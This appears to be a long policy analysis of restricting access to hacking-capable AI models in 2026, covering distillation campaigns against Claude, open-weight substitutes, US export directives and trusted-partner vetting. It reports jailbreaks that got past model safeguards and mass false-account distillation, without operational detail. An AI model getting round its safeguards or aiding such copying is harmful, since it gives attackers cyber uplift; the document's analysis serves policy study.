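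This group added a few users to the formula for expected harm, and they apparently meant no harm. Criminals who got in the same way would have had the model's full uplift when defenders had barely begun their repairs. The risk also grows with the number of partners, because each has suppliers and temporary staff whom the developer has never checked. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one case would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organisations to roughly 200 between April and June.

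### Copying a model by distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it said the companies had used about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
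| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Many ordinary programmers send more than that in a month, so no cap that businesses could accept would have stopped these campaigns. Price was not much of an obstacle either. At an assumed five cents per exchange, the three campaigns together would have cost $800,000, which is very little for a company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself. A staged rollout does not help once a model is on general sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

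Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, partly from technical records and in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. But it did not publish the records, and it competes with the three companies and has argued for tighter controls on selling chips to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

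People disagree about how good such copies are. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was weak at writing exploits. That is plausible, because someone who copies the public version of a model can collect only the answers its safeguards allow. Vetted access may therefore protect the restricted ability from copying even when the general ability is copied. The protection is incomplete, since a model that learns to code well also learns much of what hacking requires.

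### Switching to an open-weight model

Switching to another model requires no false account. The most important example so far is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge in an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to reach this level in 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight model reached it in about three months.

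GLM-5.3 has not completely caught up with the restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into exploits, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. When the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench in July, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. Limiting access to Mythos 5 therefore still keeps some capability from attackers, though less each month.

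The same joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), illustrates such a gap. The best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker who can try ten companies may not need the better model.

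Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 can already carry out some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which the model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing hacking-related data from its training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a modest promise, because an open-weight model only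 has to match another company's restricted model to remove the value of the restriction.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI tracks the lag with an index that combines many tests. CAISI has published several estimates, including one reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

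| Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | The best models from January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Digital Watch |
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | AI Security Institute |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The best current estimate is that open models lag by 6 to 7 months in hacking and 4 to 8 months overall. The overall range is wide partly because the measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the longer lag may be closer to what users would notice.

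Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the October estimate for hacking. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scores 165, so Anthropic slightly overrated GLM-5.3 in treating the two as equals. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 lead with 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. GPT-6 Astra first reached customers in September 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should match it in March or April 2027.

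### What a delay is worth

A limit still prevents some harm if a substitute arrives after m months, because attackers have to wait while defenders make repairs. In the formula for expected harm, those repairs lower the damage per unit of uplift. Say that defenders halve that damage every k months, and that the limit stops a share s of the harm for as long as there is no substitute. Then:

**share of all harm prevented = s × (1 − ½^(m/k))**

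If defenders need six months to halve the damage, half of all the harm from an unrestricted release would come in the first six months. A six-month limit that stops 60% of the harm while it lasts therefore prevents 30% of the total. The table keeps s at 60% and varies how long the limit lasts and how long defenders need to halve the damage.

| Time defenders need to halve the damage | Substitute after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
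|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | 45% | 56% |
| 6 months | 18% | 30% | 45% |
| 24 months | 5% | 10% | 18% |

A six-month delay prevents more than four times as much harm when repairs are fast as when they are slow. Repairs seem to be slow. By the end of November, nearly eight months after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. If the possible damage fell at that rate, it would take more than three years to halve, and a six-month delay would prevent only about 6% of the harm. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic disclosed many of the flaws recently.

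The formula assumes that the substitute is as good as the original. If the substitute gave attackers only 70% of the uplift, the limit would still prevent some harm after the substitute arrived, and the 30% in the middle of the table would rise to 39%. The formula also assumes that the limit does not slow down defenders who also have to wait for the model.

### The argument over imperfect limits

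Critics argue that easily avoided limits burden only honest people. A security researcher fills in forms and waits for a review, while a criminal buys a stolen account or downloads GLM-5.3. OpenAI conceded in February that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". It also expected many models with hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

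The critics also worry about false confidence, because managers who believe a dangerous model is locked away may put off repairs. Even slightly slower repairs would matter, since total harm grows in proportion to the time defenders take. In the example where the limit prevents 30% of the harm, defenders halve the damage in six months. If the limit led them to take eight months, total harm would be about the same as with no limit. Nobody appears to have measured whether limits make defenders complacent. Developers and governments can counteract complacency by saying plainly how short a delay the limit provides, as the AI Security Institute did when it described the lag as a short window for defenders to prepare.

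Supporters argue that a limit can be useful without stopping everyone. Making misuse more expensive, slower or easier to detect may be enough, because most people who would misuse a model are not very determined. Suppose there are 950 casual attackers, who would each do one unit of damage, and 50 determined ones. A limit that stops 90% of the casual attackers and none of the determined ones prevents 855 units of damage.

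| Damage by each determined attacker | Share of harm the limit prevents |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 86% |
| 10 units | 59% |
| 100 units | 14% |
| 1,000 units | 2% |

Casual attackers outnumber determined ones by 19 to one in every row, but the argument for access limits also depends on how much of the damage casual attackers do. Supporters have a strong case for harassment and crude fraud, where one offender does about as much harm as another. For attacks on power grids or hospitals, a few skilled groups could cause nearly all the damage, and a limit they can get around is worth little.

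Limits can also help developers detect misuse, because trying to get around them leaves traces. An honest customer has no reason to run hundreds of accounts, and a ban on resale lets a developer act against a reseller before anyone proves further harm. Anthropic traced some of the accounts it linked to DeepSeek to individual researchers. It also found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, though MiniMax still collected 13 million exchanges. Developers can no longer detect misuse once people move to a model on their own computers, so detection helps most while the closed model is clearly better than the ones people can run themselves.

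Uplift matters more than either side's claims about attackers, because a limit prevents nothing if a free model works equally well, as with scam messages. Such a limit also burdens honest users less, since they can switch to the free model too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because hospitals can't match a ransomware gang's ability to change tactics in a week.

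The critics are therefore right about a limit if a good substitute already exists, if the people who get around the limit do most of the damage, or if it makes defenders complacent. Supporters are right if the model is well ahead of every substitute and either casual attackers do much of the damage or defenders finish important repairs before a substitute arrives. As of December 2026, GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of every substitute at hacking, but a model no better than GPT-5.4 is not.

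## Governments deciding who gets access

Until the spring of 2026, American AI developers chose who could use their models with little government interference. That changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The White House opposed the company's plan to give more organisations access, and Claims Journal (2026) reported in early May that the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director had become more involved. For a few days at the end of June, nobody outside the companies could use the most capable new models from Anthropic or OpenAI without the government's consent.

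### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a review that developers could join if they wished. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers:

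1. ask the government whether a model under development was covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the first outside partners get the model, so the order doesn't specify how long the public might wait. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

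Some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company turned down as a trusted partner cannot sue under it.

The administration's stated reason was that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises security problems that several agencies have to handle together. The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

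### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

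Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A business customer whose internal software sends requests to Fable 5 would also have to know the nationality of everyone who uses that software, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are correct, the researchers' technique gave attackers almost no help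 that they couldn't get from other models.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

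Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the government assesses frontier models itself, and named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the office responsible. BIS had not had other departments review the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require it to.

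The administration had some grounds for caution. Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models were unusually good at hacking and accepted that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Officials who had just learned of one jailbreak could not be sure that a worse one wouldn't follow. This is a good reason for a short pause, but the argument weakens once testers have compared what the jailbreak makes possible with what older models can do. The government does not appear to have published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had other evidence.

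### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

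Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even on American soil, as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which BIS would not need if it already had that power.

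The department could reply that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a copy of it, so access amounts to release. The essay responds that the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code.

The letter was also much broader than the danger it cited, since it covered foreign nationals from every country, while the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Apparently no court had ruled by then on whether they were lawful, so the government could still try the same argument on another model.

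### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. For the next few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, the safer one. This makes some sense because the government had replaced a nationality test with vetted access, and Fable 5 was a product for the general public.

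The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the government had requested the limit and that the company had told officials who was taking part. ABC News reported that the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. The company agreed to the limit because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

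| Model | Start of restriction | Form | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Export directive | Controls lifted on 30 June, public access restored on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Export directive | Some US organisations readmitted on 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June, wider access later |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Government request | General release on 9 July, after the administration approved it |

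To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for research and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the restrictions to a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

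CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still restricted to a narrow set of American organisations when Sol went on general release. Anthropic no longer needed a licence by then, but it was still working with the government on which partners to readmit. By October, individual researchers could apply for a newer Mythos model.

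### What was voluntary

The export directive was compulsory, while the June order and the limit on GPT-5.6 Sol were formally voluntary. But the government asked OpenAI for that limit two weeks after forcing a rival's models offline. In July Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

A company might agree to a delay to avoid the risk of a longer ban. Cooperation delayed Sol's general release by 13 days, while the directive kept Fable 5 offline for 19. If a day of delay harms the company as much as a day of a ban, it should cooperate only if it thinks refusing carries more than a 68% risk of a ban like Fable's. But a ban after launch interrupts customers who already depend on the model. If that makes each day of the ban three times as harmful to the company, a 23% risk is enough.

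### The trusted-partner list

In July the government appeared to be taking over the choice of partners more permanently. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need government approval through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. Approving a partner list differs from approving a release, but it has the same effect if the release cannot begin without the list.

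Officials showed companies the finished framework on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access could reduce the risk of harm inside the company, which limits on customers cannot do.

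By September, membership of the trusted-partner programme was one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The administration does not appear to have published the list or its criteria by early December, so applicants have trouble knowing what evidence to provide or whether a refusal was a mistake.

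The government has a narrower role in Anthropic's programme, where it helps review only applications for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Anthropic does not appear to have said which agency takes part or who makes the final decision if the agency and the company disagree.

### The case for state involvement

A government may know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out, for example that a security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. In the earlier vetting example, 1% of 10,000 applicants were malicious and the developer judged 90% of each group correctly. If the government ran an equally accurate, independent check and applicants had to pass both, the number of malicious people admitted would fall from ten to one, but the number of honest people refused would rise from 990 to 1,881. That is a reasonable trade for a tier that covers attacks on power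 grids, but a poor one for routine defensive work. The benefit also depends on the government having its own information, because officials who only reread the developer's files would repeat many of the developer's mistakes.

Accountability is another reason for state involvement. A developer earns money from the customers it admits, while the victims of an attack have no say in who gets access. Voters can at least remove a government that decides badly. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

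A single rule for all developers would also stop a company from winning customers by vetting them less strictly. Developers could plan their releases more easily if they knew the rule in advance.

### The case against it

So far the US government has provided little accountability and no single rule. Voters cannot judge the criteria because they are not allowed to see them, and the government imposed the June restrictions through private letters and negotiations with individual companies. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complaining that the administration was choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight". At Kessler's hearing, a Republican also asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models,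 but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company was still discussing a possible government stake in it. A government with shares in one developer would have a financial interest in how it treated the others. These facts do not show that the government favoured OpenAI in June, since it restricted both companies' models and Anthropic's case involved a reported jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a fear among smaller and open-source developers that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

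Nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. Suppose a model has 10,000 users, 6,000 of them foreign, and 1% of each group is malicious. Barring foreigners removes 60 malicious users and 5,940 honest ones, and 1% of the remaining users are still malicious. Even if foreigners were twice as likely to be malicious, 98% of those removed would be honest. Barring foreigners makes more sense against foreign spies, the danger the June letter cited, because most of them are foreign nationals. But a spy agency can use a stolen account or pay an American to open one.

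The US government also has little control over comparable foreign models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, though it was much weaker at writing exploits. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America slowed itself down. He had earlier agreed that there was some truth in the warnings about Mythos, so he was objecting to the disadvantages of restrictions rather than denying that the models were dangerous.

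### Europe, Britain and China

The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the voluntary American framework with the compulsory rules in the European Union and China. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Toh and Jain point out that rules of this kind impose duties on developers but do little to specify who may use the model.

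The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but testing a model does not let the institute control who can use it. Britain and the EU may need access themselves, but in August it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June events as part of a shift of access decisions out of open politics and into national security.

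China's compulsory rules have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing powerful open-weight models, which people abroad can run without permission from either government.

### Should regulators run the tiers?

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should decide who can use which systems. Access would have three tiers. The learning tier would be open to almost everyone, the research and development tier would have checks that get stricter as capability rises, and the frontier tier would be open only to vetted organisations. A system would be assigned a tier on each of four criteria (capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record), and the highest would apply.

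Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is quick but lacks independent checks. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and crude. They prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies systems against published tests.

Published tests would have helped in June. A regulator could have been required to check whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything that older models did not, and Anthropic's results suggest that the technique did not. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A regulator could use this scale, but should not leave its design entirely to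 the companies whose products might be restricted.

The proposed tiers would have worked less well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and in this scheme safeguards can loosen the conditions within a tier but cannot move a system below the tier its capability requires. A strict regulator would therefore put both in the frontier tier, and the public would never have had Fable 5. A regulator could instead judge Fable 5 as customers receive it, with its filters on, and place it lower. But a serious jailbreak could then move it up a tier overnight, and the regulator would face much the same decision that Lutnick did.

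An expert body also needs the power to decide. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had barred the model. Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework, where she says people could see and question it. That would make decisions more open, but the Commerce Department is already civilian, and a civilian agency can still face political pressure.

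Any regulator will sometimes have to act before it has all the evidence. A law could let it suspend a model for seven days and require it to publish its reasons for any longer suspension. The regulator could withhold secret details from the public but would have to show them to a judge. Under that rule, testers would have had a week to compare Fable 5 with older models, and the model would have returned 12 days sooner unless the government could justify keeping it offline.

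Even a well-designed national regulator could not control foreign models that people can download. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Companies have a strong reason to follow those standards, because equipment that ignores them may not work with other companies' equipment. But an AI developer could gain customers by ignoring an access tier.

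## Who is left out

Whether a company or a government controls access, some people with honest reasons to use a model will not get it. A district hospital may not be able to afford it. A freelance security researcher may have the money but lack the documents that vetting requires. A large European bank can pay and prove its identity but may have to wait while American banks use the model.

These controls exclude users for different reasons, though critics often treat the exclusions as a single complaint about fairness. Price excludes a hospital that cannot pay, vetted access excludes a researcher who does not qualify, and invitation-only early access excludes a bank that is not invited. Halving the price would help only the hospital, and opening applications to everyone would still leave the hospital unable to pay.

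### Those who cannot pay

GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in in the AI Security Institute's tests cost $168, and a defender who tests a similar network the same way would pay about as much. That is about two months of GDP per person in Ethiopia (roughly $1,000 a year), but less than a day of GDP per person in the United States (nearly $90,000 a year). Anthropic priced a million output tokens from Claude Mythos Preview at $125, or more than six weeks of GDP per person in Ethiopia.

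Organisations buy most of these tests, so their budgets matter more than personal incomes. For example, a hospital with $5,000 a year for computer security could afford at most 29 runs, while one with $500,000 could afford nearly 3,000. Weitzman's comparison suggests that price distributes a good badly when buyers are this unequal.

Falling prices help, but slowly. If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it will be two to three years before a run costs an Ethiopian the same share of income as it costs an American today. Attackers may have a free model as good as GPT-6 Astra before then, by next spring.

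Besides paying for tokens, organisations need staff to run the model and act on what it finds. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) cites 2023 counts of 8,352 security professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States, or roughly one for every 27,000 Nigerians and one for every 700 Americans. Switching to an open-weight model would avoid the developer's price but not the staff shortage, and it would require hardware. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that AI gives the greatest defensive advantage to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems.

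### Those who cannot prove themselves

People who fail vetting can still use the public models, but Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most security work.

Individuals, however skilled, can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. That tier unblocked just four of the 50 hacking tasks in the test reported by The Hacker News. This matters to researchers who earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is real. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts about 7,200 outside researchers and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024.

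A large company applying for Red Team Access usually has the evidence already, since it publishes an annual report and may hold a security certificate for other reasons. A new testing firm may have to start from nothing. Its credentials must be in the firm's own name, so its founders may not be able to use reputations they made at a previous employer. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check in a public registry or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It accepts full documents where no public link exists, but applicants from countries with incomplete public records will probably still have more trouble.

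People with the right skills can get some of the proof cheaply, since they can earn public credit for finding a flaw without paying an audit or membership fee.

Volunteer maintainers need photo identification and a paid plan to use Mythos, and those on Claude's Pro plan have to buy extra credits. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym must also give Anthropic their real name.

Applicants with good records can be approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was expanding its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams by the time it released GPT-5.4-Cyber. But one quick approval is weak evidence about how applicants with thinner records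 fare.

### Those who were not invited

Banks are the clearest case of exclusion unrelated to money or identity. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing. London South East carried a report that Bank of America had also taken part from the start and that Morgan Stanley's chief executive had told analysts his bank had access. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that by late April banks elsewhere were scrambling to test the model and that Anthropic planned to admit European banks soon.

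In mid-May, European banks were still waiting for access to Mythos. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, on the threats Mythos posed to banks. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. The briefing could inform regulators, but banks could not use it to search their own systems. *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access*, published by Traders Union, a minor financial site, reported that Bailey attributed the British banks' wait to political delays in the United States, which would mean Anthropic was not the only obstacle.

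Security companies also wanted access so that they could build products with it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Some companies have since advertised their approval. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated zones, says it was the first company in its line of business to announce that it had joined Anthropic's verification programme. Socket, another security company, has advertised its place in OpenAI's first group in a banner above its news articles, including *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). Customers may prefer an approved supplier even if its product is no better.

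To measure the effect of early access, Mosk compared the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms already barred. Relative to the barred firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them.

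These results are good evidence of an advantage in finding and fixing flaws, but they do not show that the companies won customers, which Mosk did not study. Part of the difference could have other causes, because Anthropic chose the partners and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

The companies left out got unexpected help from outside researchers. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, presumably because the partners were finding those flaws first. The same researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software.

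Anthropic ended the invitation-only arrangement in October, but early members kept an advantage. They move into Specialized Access, the highest tier, while new applicants to that tier go through an in-depth review with no target date.

The early membership was also concentrated in rich countries. All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries where Anthropic added partners in June. Of these, only India is not a high-income country, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Gorsky found no African government, operator or university among the members, although Anthropic had not named most of them.

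A partner's location matters less than who uses its software, and Anthropic noted that most of the June partners supply critical infrastructure to many other countries. An African hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in it. But Huawei was among the companies that could not use Mythos, and Gorsky cites an estimate that it built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. African operators chose Huawei for its prices and financing, years before anyone could know the choice would affect their access to AI.

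### Attackers choose the weakest target

Leaving small defenders out can be dangerous as well as unfair. Suppose ten systems are equally valuable to attackers, and ten attackers each make one attempt. An attempt succeeds 50% of the time against an unprotected system and 10% of the time against one whose owner has used a restricted model to find and repair flaws. The developer could give the model to eight of the owners, or give all ten a more limited tool that cuts the success rate to 20%.

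| Who gets protection | Break-ins if attackers pick at random | Break-ins if attackers pick the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Eight owners, strong protection | 1.8 | 5 |
| All ten owners, weaker protection | 2 | 2 |

Protecting eight systems prevents 64% of break-ins if attackers pick targets at random, but none if they look for the weakest target, because all ten attackers then go after the two unprotected systems. Weaker protection for everyone is the better policy if more than about 6% of attackers look for the weakest target.

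Partial protection can even increase the total damage. Suppose the two unprotected systems belong to small hospitals that take longer to recover, so a break-in there does 1.5 units of damage instead of one. If no system is protected, attackers have no reason to prefer the hospitals and do 5.5 units of damage on average. Once the other eight systems are protected, all the attackers turn to the hospitals and do 7.5 units.

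The example fits criminals who will take money from anyone better than it fits spies, because a spy who wants one ministry's files gains nothing by breaking into a hospital. It also assumes that protecting one system does nothing for the others, but a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. The argument is therefore strongest for weaknesses that only a system's owner can fix, such as bad passwords and forgotten servers, and for software whose makers have no access.

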